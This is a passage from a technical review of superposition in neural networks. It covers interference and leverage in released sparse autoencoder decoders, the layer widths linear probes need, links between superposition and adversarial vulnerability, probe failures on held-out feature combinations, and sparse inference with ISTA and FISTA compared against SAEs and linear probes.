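The random dictionaries had ratios of 1.0000 to 1.0005, while the 40 released matrices had ratios of 1.0055 to 1.2018. A ratio close to 1 is not evidence that training arranged the features well, because random directions have slightly lower ratios.

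Average interference is modestly above its lower bound. The highest ratio is for an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. At this size, the typical interference per pair is at least 0.0151, and a ratio of 1.2018 raises it to 0.0166. Low-leverage features account for a disproportionate share of the increase.

EleutherAI, a research group, released two sets of autoencoders that test whether training an autoencoder produces uneven leverage regardless of what the activations contain. One set was trained on SmolLM2-135M and the other on a copy of the model with random weights, using the same recipe, data and ten layers. The ratios ranged from 1.0105 to 1.1351 for the trained model and from 1.0038 to 1.0065 for the random copy, and the trained model's ratio was higher at every layer. So the training procedure alone adds little, and most of the excess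 reflects something about the trained model. This result rests on one small model, because Borobia and colleagues know of no other such pair.

The choice of layer affected the ratio more than the number of features did. For Qwen3-8B, the ratio fell from 1.2018 at layer 17 to 1.0178 at layer 30. In the three Pythia-160m autoencoders, all for the same layer, it stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 while the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,536. The standard deviation of leverage divided by its mean rose from 0.28 to 0.47 over the same range. These two measures can diverge because the ratio depends mostly on the lowest leverages, whereas the standard deviation also reflects the highest.

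Low leverage also limits yes/no readings. In the small dictionary, a₂ = 0.5a₁ − a₃, so a₂ + a₃ = 0.5a₁. When features 2 and 3 are on together, the activation vector lies halfway between the vector for no features and the vector for feature 1 alone. As with the pentagon, no linear probe with a threshold can then tell correctly, for every input, whether feature 2 is on.

In a large dictionary, the same thing must eventually happen to any feature that the others can imitate with small coefficients. For a feature with leverage ℓ of at most 1/2, Borobia and colleagues prove that every linear probe with a threshold fails on some combination of at most k active features once

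k ≥ 1 + √((m − 1)ℓ/(1 − ℓ))

With 32,768 features in 2,048 dimensions and perfectly even leverage, every ℓ is 1/16 and the formula guarantees failure from k = 48 active features. A single feature with a leverage of 0.0044, a fourteenth of the average, would lower that threshold to 13. The thresholds for the released matrices ranged from 13 to 45, and each was lower than that of the random dictionary of the same shape, by 4 to 40 active features.

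These figures describe the worst case, which is the feature with the lowest leverage and whichever combination of other features is hardest for it. They don't show how often such combinations occur in text, or that reading succeeds below the stated number. Feature 2 in the small dictionary has a leverage of 5/9, which is too high for the formula to apply, yet reading it fails with two active features. Borobia and colleagues describe random dictionaries as "still safe" where released ones already fail, but their condition can only establish failure.

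The absolute numbers also mean little because the Qwen autoencoders use 50 active features per input. By this standard, the perfectly even dictionary is guaranteed to fail once 48 features are active, so even it would fail in normal use. Only the difference from a random dictionary is informative, and it comes from the same leverages as the ratio, so it doesn't independently confirm the ratio. Borobia and colleagues did not test whether either number predicts how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations or how well researchers can steer a model with it.

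Some columns may also belong to dead latents, autoencoder features that never activate on real data. These columns change the leverage of all the others but don't affect what the autoencoder does. Removing them requires activation data, which the study did not use. If one set has more dead latents than the other, this could affect the comparison between the trained and random models.

### When a feature and its probe point in different directions

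All three probes for feature 2 lie within 12 degrees of its feature direction, but a probe does not need to be close to a feature's direction to read it accurately. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel to one another and each is nearly orthogonal to its own probe.

The construction starts from m + 2 unit vectors that are nearly orthogonal to one another: c₁, …, cₘ, one for each feature, and two extra vectors, a\* and b\*. The feature directions and probes are

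aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*

With λ = 3, two different feature directions have an inner product of about 9 and lengths of about 3.2, so the angle between them is only 26 degrees. Two different probes are also about 26 degrees apart. A feature direction and its own probe share only the cᵢ part, so bᵢ·aᵢ is about 1 and the angle between them is 84 degrees. A linear reading still works, because it only needs bᵢ·aᵢ to be close to 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ to be close to 0, and both conditions hold.

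Every active feature adds to the same large component along a\*. The probes have almost no component along a\*, so this hardly affects their readings. The probes also have a large component along b\*, but it has just as little effect because the activations have almost no component along b\*.

Using the feature directions as probes would work very badly here. Each probe reads 10 for its own feature and 9 for every other, so after rescaling, each other active feature adds 0.9 to the reading. The rescaled pseudoinverse avoids this, since its total squared interference can't exceed that of the probes Garg and colleagues construct.

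When there are more features than dimensions, the arrangement weakens the guarantee against interference, because the starting vectors can be only approximately orthogonal. If their inner products are below μ, the guaranteed limit on interference from each active feature rises from μ to (1 + λ)²μ, or 16μ for λ = 3. To guarantee the same accuracy by this argument, the layer would then need 256 times as many dimensions. The number of features it can carry still grows exponentially with its width, but the arrangement is a clear disadvantage in a network with limited width.

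Limits on the lengths of the vectors rule it out. The response bᵢ·aᵢ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If neither vector is longer than 1 and the response must be close to 1, the angle has to be close to zero. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that if no feature direction or probe is longer than γ and every reading is accurate to within ε, the cosine between a feature direction and its probe is at least (1 − ε)/γ². For γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.99, and a companion bound keeps the cosine between any two feature directions below about 0.15. γ has to be near 1 to have this effect, since γ = 3.2 is enough to allow the example with λ = 3.

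If the feature direction has length 1, the length of a rescaled probe is one over the cosine of the angle between them. This length therefore measures both how far the probe has turned from the feature direction and how much extra noise it picks up.

### Which autoencoder weights give a feature's direction

A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each feature, an encoder vector and a decoder vector, and after training they usually differ. The autoencoder computes the feature's value by taking the inner product of the encoder vector and the activations, adding a bias, and applying a nonlinear function. The decoder vector multiplied by that value is the feature's contribution to the reconstruction. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been unsure which of the two vectors is the feature's "true" direction. Here, the decoder vector is the feature direction and the encoder vector is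 the probe direction, and there is no reason to expect them to match.

Mixing them up can matter a great deal, for example when a researcher steers a model by adding a feature to its activations. In the construction with λ = 3, adding aᵢ raises the reading of feature i by about 1 and leaves the others almost unchanged. Adding the probe bᵢ instead raises the reading of feature i by 10 and every other reading by 9. The decoder vectors are therefore the right choice for adding or removing a feature, or for measuring how much two features overlap. The right choice for detecting a feature is the encoder with its bias and nonlinear step, or a new probe calculated from the whole decoder.

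Borobia and colleagues used only decoder matrices, so their ratios describe the best linear probes for the decoder directions, regardless of what the autoencoders' own encoders do.

An autoencoder uses its decoder vectors as feature directions to reconstruct activations, but the network itself may not use those directions. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score therefore doesn't show that the decoder has found the network's own feature directions, and any leverage or interference calculated from the decoder depends on whether it has.

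## How many features linear probes can read at once

Only active features interfere, so the error in a reading depends on how many are active at once and whether their contributions cancel or add up.

### How interference grows

Suppose every feature direction has length 1 and serves as its own probe. When k other features are on, the interference when reading feature i is the sum of k inner products aᵢ·aⱼ. If the directions are random, each inner product is as likely to be negative as positive and has a variance of 1/d. The variances of independent terms add, so the sum has a variance of k/d and a standard deviation of √(k/d). *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that the variance is still at most k/d when the features take other values between −1 and 1.

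This slow growth relies on cancellation. If all k active features push the reading in the same direction, nothing cancels and the interference can approach kμ, where μ is the largest overlap between any two feature directions.

The table compares the two situations for 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, using a normal approximation for the overlaps. The last column assumes that the active features are the k features that raise the probe's reading most.

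| Active features (k) | Typical interference, √(k/d) | Interference from the k worst features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 0.14 | 4.3 |
| 320 | 0.28 | 15 |

With 20 active features, a typical reading is off by 0.07, which is far too little to matter with a threshold of 1/2. If the active features are the 20 that interfere most, they raise the reading by 1.2, so the probe outputs more for an absent feature than it would if only that feature were active. Quadrupling the number of active features doubles the typical interference but almost quadruples the worst-case interference.

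Overlaps between random directions shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so the width d has to grow in proportion to k to keep the typical interference constant, and roughly in proportion to k² to keep the worst interference constant.

### A width that works for every combination

Garg and colleagues study the worst case: the smallest width at which some choice of feature directions and linear probes reads all m features to within ε, on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. For a fixed ε, they prove that a width of order k² log m is enough and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary, where the constant factors can depend on ε.

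The proof that k² log m is enough uses the feature directions as probes. Suppose all directions have length 1 and every pair has an inner product below μ in absolute value. At most k active features disturb any reading, and each changes it by less than μ. The error is therefore below kμ, so μ = ε/k keeps it below ε.

Random directions have overlaps this small if the layer is wide enough. Let each of a direction's d entries be +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, which makes its length exactly 1. The inner product of two such directions is an average of d random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such an average strays from zero, gives

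chance that |aᵢ·aⱼ| exceeds μ ≤ 2e^(−dμ²/2)

There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair exceeds μ is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). This is no more than δ if

d ≥ (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

For any δ below 1, at least one draw must succeed, so suitable directions exist. The required width depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, so for fixed k and ε, the number of readable features can grow exponentially with the layer's width.

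### Why every linear method needs nearly that width

When there are at least twice as many features as dimensions, the minimum overlap between directions means that kμ can stay below ε only if the width is at least of order k²/ε². Shi and colleagues point out that this restricts only proofs that rely on the largest overlap, so it does not prove the lower bound. Other probes might do better, and the nearly parallel feature directions in the previous section show that large overlaps do not always prevent an accurate reading.

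Garg and colleagues therefore work with the responses bᵢ·aⱼ of arbitrary probes bᵢ to arbitrary feature directions aⱼ. If the readings are accurate to within ε, each probe's response to its own feature is close to 1. Fewer than k other features can each shift a probe in the same direction by more than ε/k, since turning on k such features together would cause an error above ε. So each probe has fewer than 2k responses to other features that exceed ε/k in absolute value, because at least k of any 2k such responses would have the same sign.

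The rest of the proof shows that any layer that is too narrow has such a probe. Alon's theorem, which earlier limited the worst pair in the whole layer, also applies within any group of r features, because the probes' responses to those features form a matrix of rank at most d. If d is below a constant times (k²/log k) log r, every group of r features contains a pair in which one feature shifts the other's probe by more than ε/k.

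This gives one large response per group, but the proof needs 2k for a single probe. Garg and colleagues represent each feature as a point and draw a line between two points if either feature shifts the other's probe by more than ε/k. Since every group of r points contains at least one line, Turán's theorem from graph theory guarantees at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines in total. Each line represents at least one large response, so the average number per probe is at least m/(2r) − 1/2. Choosing r = m/(4k + 1) makes this 2k, which contradicts the assumption that the readings are accurate.

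With 100,000 features and k = 20, r is about 1,235. If the layer is too narrow, some probe has at least 40 features that each shift it by more than ε/20, and at least 20 of them shift it in the same direction.

The value-reading theorem also requires m to be larger than 5k³/ε². For k = 20 and ε = 0.5, that means more than 160,000 features. Garg and colleagues consider the restriction minor because they are mainly interested in k up to about log m. The lower bound applies only to linear readings, and nonlinear decoders can work with a width of order k log(m/k).

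### Adding a bias and an activation function

A ReLU removed some interference in the earlier examples, but for on/off features, adding a bias and an activation function to each probe does not substantially reduce the required width. Garg and colleagues prove that the width must still grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k).

A linear probe with a suitable threshold can detect a feature as well as a neuron with an increasing activation function can, because such a function cannot reverse the order of two weighted sums. If the neuron's output is positive exactly when the feature is on, its weighted sum must be higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it, so a threshold on that sum separates the two groups.

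Probes that use a threshold need the same width. We can scale the probe so that its response to its own feature is 1. The threshold must then be below 1, or the probe would miss the feature when it is on alone. By the argument with Turán's theorem, a layer that is too narrow has k other features that each shift the reading by more than 1/k in the same direction. If the shifts are upward, together they push the reading above 1 when the probe's own feature is absent, and the probe gives a false alarm. If they are downward, they cancel the feature's own signal. Complete cancellation takes slightly larger shifts, but this changes only the constant in the bound.

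A ReLU can still make readings more accurate on average, as it did for two features with opposite directions. It may also reduce the width by a constant factor. The limit also applies to the encoder of a ReLU sparse autoencoder.

### A fixed set of active features

The worst-case proof bounds each overlap separately and assumes that all k add up without cancelling. Vompa instead bounds their sum, in which most of the overlaps cancel. This reduces the sufficient width from order k² log m to order k log m, but it also changes what the result guarantees.

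Vompa fixes a set of at most k active features, then draws the dictionary at random. Each feature direction is an independent, uniformly random unit vector and also serves as that feature's probe. The active features can take any values between −1 and 1, and these values may depend on one another but not on the dictionary.

Under these assumptions, the chance that the interference in one reading reaches t is at most 2e^(−dt²/(2k)). Adding this up over all m probes gives a sufficient width:

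d ≥ (2k/((1 − α)²ε²)) ln(2m/δ)

Here δ is the permitted chance that the interference in any reading exceeds its share of the error, and α is the fraction of ε reserved for noise. Reserving a fifth of the error for noise raises the required width by 56 per cent. The noise must also meet a separate condition, which becomes stricter as m grows. A fixed split is cautious, because independent noise and interference rarely reach their limits together.

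To check the theory, Vompa simulated 2 to 24 active features, dictionaries of 512 to 4,096 features, and widths of 64 to 512. It ran 40,000 trials of each combination without noise, choosing the active features at random and setting each to 1. Vompa compared the measured failure rate with a normal approximation of the interference, leaving out settings with fewer than 100 failures. The approximation came closer to the measurements as failures became rarer, down to the smallest measurable rate of 0.25 per cent. The results were similar for three ways of drawing the random directions.

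These simulations confirm the calculation for random dictionaries, but they don't test whether a trained network has such a dictionary. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

The chance δ refers to a random draw of the dictionary, but a trained network has one fixed dictionary, which works for some sets of active features and fails for others. If the frequency of each set does not depend on the dictionary, the share of inputs that fail is at most δ on average over dictionaries, though a particular dictionary can do worse. There are about 4 × 10⁸¹ ways to choose 20 features from 100,000, so a 1 per cent failure rate across these sets would mean that about 4 × 10⁷⁹ of them fail.

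### One budget, two sufficient widths

Suppose a layer carries 100,000 on/off features, at most 20 of which are active at once. A researcher wants every reading to be within 0.5 of the correct value, so that a threshold of 0.5 works for all of them. She accepts a failure probability of 0.01. There is no noise, so α can be zero.

Vompa's formula gives

(2 × 20/0.5²) × ln(200,000/0.01) = 160 × 16.8 ≈ 2,690 dimensions

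The worst-case construction requires every overlap to be below 0.5/20 = 0.025. Its formula gives

(2/0.025²) × (2 ln 100,000 + ln 100) = 3,200 × 27.6 ≈ 88,400 dimensions

The 0.01 has a different meaning in each calculation. In the worst-case construction, it is the chance that the random draw produces an unsuitable dictionary. If the draw succeeds, the probes work for every set of 20 features. The width of 2,690 only makes failure unlikely for a set chosen without regard to the dictionary.

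The worst-case construction hardly achieves superposition here, since 100,000 dimensions would allow orthogonal directions and exact readings. With 22 active features, it would need 107,000 dimensions, more than orthogonal directions require. It is more useful for larger dictionaries, because each tenfold increase in the number of features adds only 14,700 dimensions. For a billion features, it needs about 147,000.

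Neither 2,690 nor 88,400 is a necessary width. Vompa's normal approximation lowers the typical-case figure from 2,690 to about 2,300. The 2,690 figure is also the width for getting all 100,000 readings right at once. If the researcher needs only one reading to be right, she can replace m by 1 in the formula, and about 850 dimensions are enough.

A different proof also reduces the worst-case figure. It applies Vompa's limit on the sum to every possible set of 20 active features, instead of limiting every overlap. The interference is largest when each active value is +1 or −1, so there are 2²⁰ patterns of values to check for each set. Allowing for all these cases adds about 202 to the logarithm in the typical-case formula, which was 16.8, and gives 35,000 dimensions. The logarithm of the number of sets grows roughly in proportion to k, so covering them all brings back the factor of k². Vompa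 fixes the active set to avoid this factor.

The next table shows how the three sufficient widths change with k while the rest of the budget stays the same.

| Active features (k) | One fixed set | Every set, limiting each sum | Every set, limiting each overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 670 | 2,900 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 1,340 | 9,900 | 22,100 |
| 20 | 2,690 | 35,000 | 88,400 |
| 40 | 5,380 | 126,300 | 353,700 |

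The theorem of Garg and colleagues has an unspecified constant, so it doesn't give a numerical minimum width. The earlier result of Borobia and colleagues on leverage gives one, because some feature must have a leverage of at most d/m. With 100,000 features, this means thresholds fail on some set of 20 whenever the width is below 360. The smallest width that handles every set of 20 on/off features therefore lies between 360 and 35,000.

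Accurate value readings need much more width than yes/no readings, because the sufficient widths grow in proportion to 1/ε². Reducing the error ε from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies them by 25, which raises the typical-case width to about 67,000. Weakly active features also increase the width. If an active feature can have a value as low as 0.5, the error must be below 0.25 to distinguish it from an absent feature, which makes the sufficient width four times as large.

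Most failures in this budget would be false alarms, because on any input 99,980 probes read absent features and only 20 read active ones. The largest error therefore almost certainly belongs to an absent feature. A threshold somewhat above 1/2 would reduce the total number of mistakes.

### Features that occur together

The typical-case result holds for any fixed set of active features, so the fact that some features regularly occur together does not by itself invalidate it. However, training may have arranged the directions of these features in relation to one another. The dictionary would then depend on which features tend to be active, contrary to Vompa's assumption.

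Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions. When a text mentions both, each raises the other's reading, which makes both easier to detect. But in a text about Christmas in July, the overlap raises the reading for "December" even though that feature is absent.

Even weak overlaps matter if features that often occur together overlap a probe with the same sign. In 2,690 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.019 in absolute value. Suppose 20 such features each have an overlap of +0.025 with the probe for some absent feature. When all 20 are present, they raise the probe's reading by 0.5, the entire permitted error. If the signs were random, overlaps of the same size would typically add up to only 0.11.

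Training can also make interference smaller than in a random dictionary. Shi and colleagues note that features that rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little harm. A researcher can check which effect dominates by measuring a probe's readings on real inputs that lack its feature. If k features are on at a time and their overlaps are random, the readings' spread should be about √(k/d). If the spread is much larger or the average is far from zero, she can't rely on the typical-case width.

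### Inputs that align small overlaps

The typical-case guarantee also fails if someone examines the network and then chooses an input to mislead a probe, because the active features then depend on the dictionary. A probe meant to withstand such inputs must meet the worst-case standard.

Adversarial examples show that this is a practical concern. They are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a network to make a mistake. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is a major cause of them, and perhaps the main one. An attacker can make small changes to many features, chosen so that their overlaps all push the target reading in the same direction. The combined effect can be too large for a negative bias to suppress, and the resulting errors can then contribute to a similar attack on the next layer.

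In the 2,690-dimensional layer from the budget, with random directions, a probe's squared overlaps with the other 99,999 features add up to about 37, and the square root of this is 6.1. Suppose an attacker changes the list of feature values by a vector of length 0.1, about 2 per cent of the length of a list with 20 ones. This changes each feature by only about 0.0003 on average. If the attacker makes each change proportional to the corresponding overlap, the reading shifts by 0.61, more than the permitted error. A random change of the same length would typically shift it by 0.002.

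This attack makes every feature slightly active, so neither guarantee for k active features covers it directly. In a layer of 88,400 dimensions, the same attack would shift the reading by only about 0.11. The calculation also assumes the attacker fully controls each feature's value, but a real attacker changes pixels or words, and there may be no input that produces the ideal combination.

### Evidence from attacks on networks

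Elhage and colleagues found in their toy models that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment by training 30 networks of the same kind, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, on data with different levels of sparsity. They attacked each network with changes to its inputs a tenth as long as the average input. Networks that represented more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped noticeably where features formed opposite pairs.

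Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs being attacked, so these networks differed in more than superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make attacks harder. They also ran the experiment in reverse by training networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, this reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

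Elimadi (2026) repeated that result in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* and found that the networks trained on attacks had dropped more features. In a further test with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, they dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four sparsity levels. But the weak features had values of at most 0.2, while the attacks had lengths of about 1 or more. An attack could therefore overwhelm a weak feature directly, and training would favor dropping it even without interference. The experiment explains how training on attacks can reduce superposition, but it does not show that superposition made the original networks vulnerable.

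Gorton and Lewis also studied a realistic network, the image classifier ResNet18, by training sparse autoencoders on its activations. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately than those of standard versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. At the last of the network's four stages, the average number of active autoencoder features rose from 126 on normal images to 351 under a strong attack that adjusts the image in many steps, but only to 128 under a simpler one-step attack.

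This fits the idea that strong attacks activate many interfering features, but both measurements are indirect. An autoencoder trained on normal images might also use more features for any activation vector that is unusual enough. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 itself, so they could not measure how much superposition contributes to the network's vulnerability.

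Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether overlaps between features predict the form of an attack. They trained small linear classifiers that had to pass information about many classes through fewer dimensions, then calculated the most effective attack from the directions for each class. Attacks found by following the network's gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the calculated ones for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. In a linear network, the calculated attack is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so the two should agree closely.

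Stevinson and colleagues' results on attacks that transfer between networks are more informative. The success rate of these attacks rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar. They also found the predicted patterns in transformer-based image classifiers, mostly after adding a narrow layer to force superposition. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. A layer wide enough for the worst case would therefore protect a probe's readings from aligned interference, but not from attacks that work in other ways.

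## When linear probes fail on new combinations of features

A fitted probe only has to work on the examples used to fit it. If some features always appear together in those examples, fitting can find a direction that cancels their interference exactly, even if the probe fails on other combinations. More test data from the same source won't reveal the problem, because it contains the same combinations.

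### A held-out pairing

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, analyse a small case with three features in two dimensions. One or two features are active at a time, and an active feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With 120 degrees between the directions, their set-up is

a₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The probe classifies whether feature 1 is above 0.5. The training examples pair feature 1 with feature 2, or feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3.

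The probe (0.5, 0.29) outputs 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, so it gives the exact value of feature 1 whenever those two are active. It outputs −0.5 for feature 3, which does no harm in training because features 1 and 3 never occur together.

| Active features | Reading | Correct with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | z₁ | 100% |
| 2 and 3 (training) | −0.5z₃ | 100% |
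| 1 and 3 (held out) | z₁ − 0.5z₃ | 75% |

If features 1 and 3 both have the value 0.8, the reading is 0.4 and the probe misses feature 1. Every error is a miss, because feature 3 can only lower the reading. If feature 1 were a sign of danger, the probe would classify some dangerous inputs as safe.

How much accuracy the probe loses depends on the angles. If its response to feature 3 is −c, its accuracy on the held-out pairing is 1 − c/2 for c up to 1/2, and 1/2 + 1/(8c) beyond that. Moving a₂ to 150 degrees from a₁, and a₃ to 100 degrees on the other side, raises c to 0.94 and lowers the accuracy to 63 per cent.

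At 120 degrees, the linear probe (0.5, 0) does much better on the held-out pairing than the first probe. It responds with −0.25 to both feature 2 and feature 3. With a threshold of 0.375, it is right for 94 per cent of inputs in either pairing that includes feature 1, and for all inputs in the pairing of features 2 and 3. Fitting does not select it because the first probe makes no training errors. If training included all three pairings equally often, fitting would select the second probe, which would be right for 96 per cent of inputs, compared with 92 per cent for the first.

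A researcher who suspects this kind of failure can refit the probe with the missing combination included in the training data. Any improvement is due to the change in training examples. Any remaining errors may come from crowding. In this example, no linear probe can be perfect on both pairings that include feature 1, because each pairing requires a different boundary.

In a layer with three neurons and linearly independent directions, fitting the value of feature 1 on the two training pairings would be enough to find the exact probe. *Beyond Decodability*, a study of image models, proves that perfect generalisation to new combinations is possible when representations are linear sums of their parts. But in its experiments, models trained from scratch often lacked this additive structure even when linear probes could decode the features, and only diverse training data produced it. A probe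 can therefore also fail on new combinations because the activations lack the additive structure that the theory assumes.

Sometimes a probe learns the wrong feature. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, fitted a linear classifier to tell ChatGPT's text from human text, using a dataset in which the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. When they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Reducing interference would not fix such a probe, since it may already detect punctuation accurately.

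### Searching for a sparse explanation

In the three-feature example, the activation vector still determines which features are active. When features 1 and 3 are both 0.8, the vector is (1.2, −0.69). Features 1 and 2 could produce this vector only if feature 2 were −0.8, which is impossible. Features 2 and 3 would also need a negative value, so only features 1 and 3 remain. The linear probe's answer of 0.4 is the value feature 1 would have in the impossible solution with feature 2.

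A decoder could therefore try every pair on each input and keep the one that fits. With 20 active features out of 100,000, there are far too many sets to try. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements, replaces this search with a problem that a computer can solve efficiently. For each activation vector h, the decoder looks for the values z that minimise

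½|h − Az|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

Here A is the dictionary. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of h, and the second penalises activity with weight λ, which pushes most values to exactly zero. Statisticians call this problem the Lasso.

Recovery is possible when different sparse sets of features produce clearly different activation vectors. The standard condition is the restricted isometry property. It requires that for every list x with at most 2k nonzero entries,

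(1 − δ)|x|² ≤ |Ax|² ≤ (1 + δ)|x|²

Two lists with k active features each differ in at most 2k entries, so the condition stops the network from mapping them to nearly the same point. Vompa cites a 2008 proof by Candès that if δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, minimising the sum of absolute values recovers the list stably. Random dictionaries satisfy the condition at a width of order k log(m/k), for every set of k features at once. The three-feature example does not satisfy it, and works only because feature values can't be negative.

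Linear probes are guaranteed to work for every set of k active features only if the width grows nearly as k². For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare about 920 dimensions for sparse recovery with about 20,000 for linear reading. These numbers are k ln(m/k) and (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), where m is the total number of features, with constant factors dropped, so neither is a reliable estimate of the width required.

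In their simulations, with up to 200 features, sparse recovery began to work at about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions. That would raise the earlier figure of 920 to about 1,840, while the constant for linear probes remains unknown. For the earlier example of 100,000 features with 20 active, the same rule gives about 340 dimensions, compared with the 2,690 that suffice for linear probes on one fixed set. These estimates extrapolate a long way from small problems without noise and assume that the decoder knows the dictionary.

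### One algorithm, step by step

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves the Lasso by repeatedly correcting a guess. For features that can't be negative, it works like this:

1. Set every value zᵢ to zero.
2. Calculate the residual r = h − Az, which is the part of the activation vector that the current values don't explain.
3. Add η(aᵢ·r) to each zᵢ, where η is a small step size.
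4. Subtract ηλ from each zᵢ and set any negative result to zero.
5. Return to step 2 until the values stop changing.

The step size η must be at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ. That eigenvalue is 4.5 in the example, so η can be at most about 0.22. The table shows the result for h = (1.2, −0.69) with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.05.

| Round | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
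| 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Limit | 0.77 | 0 | 0.72 |
| True value | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

After one round, feature 3 seems to be absent because its own signal adds 0.8 to the inner product a₃·h and feature 1 adds −0.8, which makes the total zero. Feature 3 becomes visible in the residual once the algorithm subtracts feature 1's contribution from h. The penalty makes the final values slightly too low, and a smaller λ would bring them closer to 0.8.

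The first round, starting from zero, computes ReLU(η(aᵢ·h) − ηλ) for each feature. This is the encoder of a ReLU sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose encoder vectors point along the feature directions. A trained SAE can learn other encoder vectors and biases, but it still makes only one pass, so it never subtracts one feature's contribution to h before computing the next feature's activation.

Researchers call this amortised inference, because the SAE learns a fixed encoder during training and applies it to every input instead of running a new search each time. The difference between its output and the Lasso solution is the amortisation gap. Closing the gap takes computing time, typically 100 to 300 rounds of FISTA, a faster version of ISTA that carries momentum from one round to the next.

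A more powerful encoder does not necessarily help with new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 neurons to an SAE's encoder and trained it on the two permitted pairings of the small example. It reconstructed the feature values for those pairings almost perfectly, but for the held-out pairing it still returned combinations from training.

### Experiments with known features

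Barin-Pacela and colleagues then repeated the held-out design with 50 to 10,000 features in random directions, usually with ten active at a time. When feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list in training and from the second half in the test. Training inputs without feature 1 drew on both halves. In training, feature 1 was therefore always off when any feature from the second half was active, and a linear probe could learn to use this pattern.

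For each method, they trained the same kind of classifier to decide whether feature 1 was above 0.5. On the held-out combinations, the classifier for FISTA with the true dictionary was correct about 97 per cent of the time at every size. The activation vectors therefore contained the information needed to classify feature 1, and sparse inference could recover it.

A researcher who doesn't have the true dictionary has to learn one. The classical method alternates between inferring feature values with FISTA and adjusting the directions to fit them. For up to 500 features, this method reached 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. In another experiment, with 100 features in 47 dimensions, it reached 88 per cent and the probe 68 per cent once there were at least 1,000 training examples. The SAEs did worse than the linear probe in that experiment, however many examples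 they had.

With thousands of features, the learned dictionary fell behind the linear probe. To see why, Barin-Pacela and colleagues matched each recovered feature to a true one and averaged the correlations between their values, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. The score fell to about 0.3 for the learned dictionary at 10,000 features, and below 0.1 for linear probes fitted to all the features, although the probes' outputs for feature 1 still ranked inputs well.

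An SAE can fail because its encoder stops too early or because its dictionary is wrong. To distinguish these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the decoders of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with FISTA. Scores stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, whereas the classical method reached 0.75 to 0.95 with its own dictionary. At 5,000 features with ten active, an SAE with a ReLU encoder activated about 120 features per input, and about one of them was correct. The Top-K SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest values, was an exception at 100 features, where its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones. This advantage disappeared at 5,000 features.

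The October 2026 text concludes that the dictionary is the main obstacle. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead blamed the one-pass encoder in the abstract they published with the conference version in August. They reported that per-input inference helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary.

The detailed results fit the later conclusion better, though not perfectly. At 5,000 features, replacing the encoder and choosing the best λ raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, while the score reached about 0.95 with the true dictionary. The encoder causes some of the loss, but most of it remains after the encoder is replaced.

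### Linear probes against SAEs in language models

In real language models, simple linear probes have been hard to outperform. Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with five standard methods on 113 yes/no classification datasets, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes were linear classifiers fitted to the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the two classes. The standard methods, which included a linear classifier, used the raw activations.

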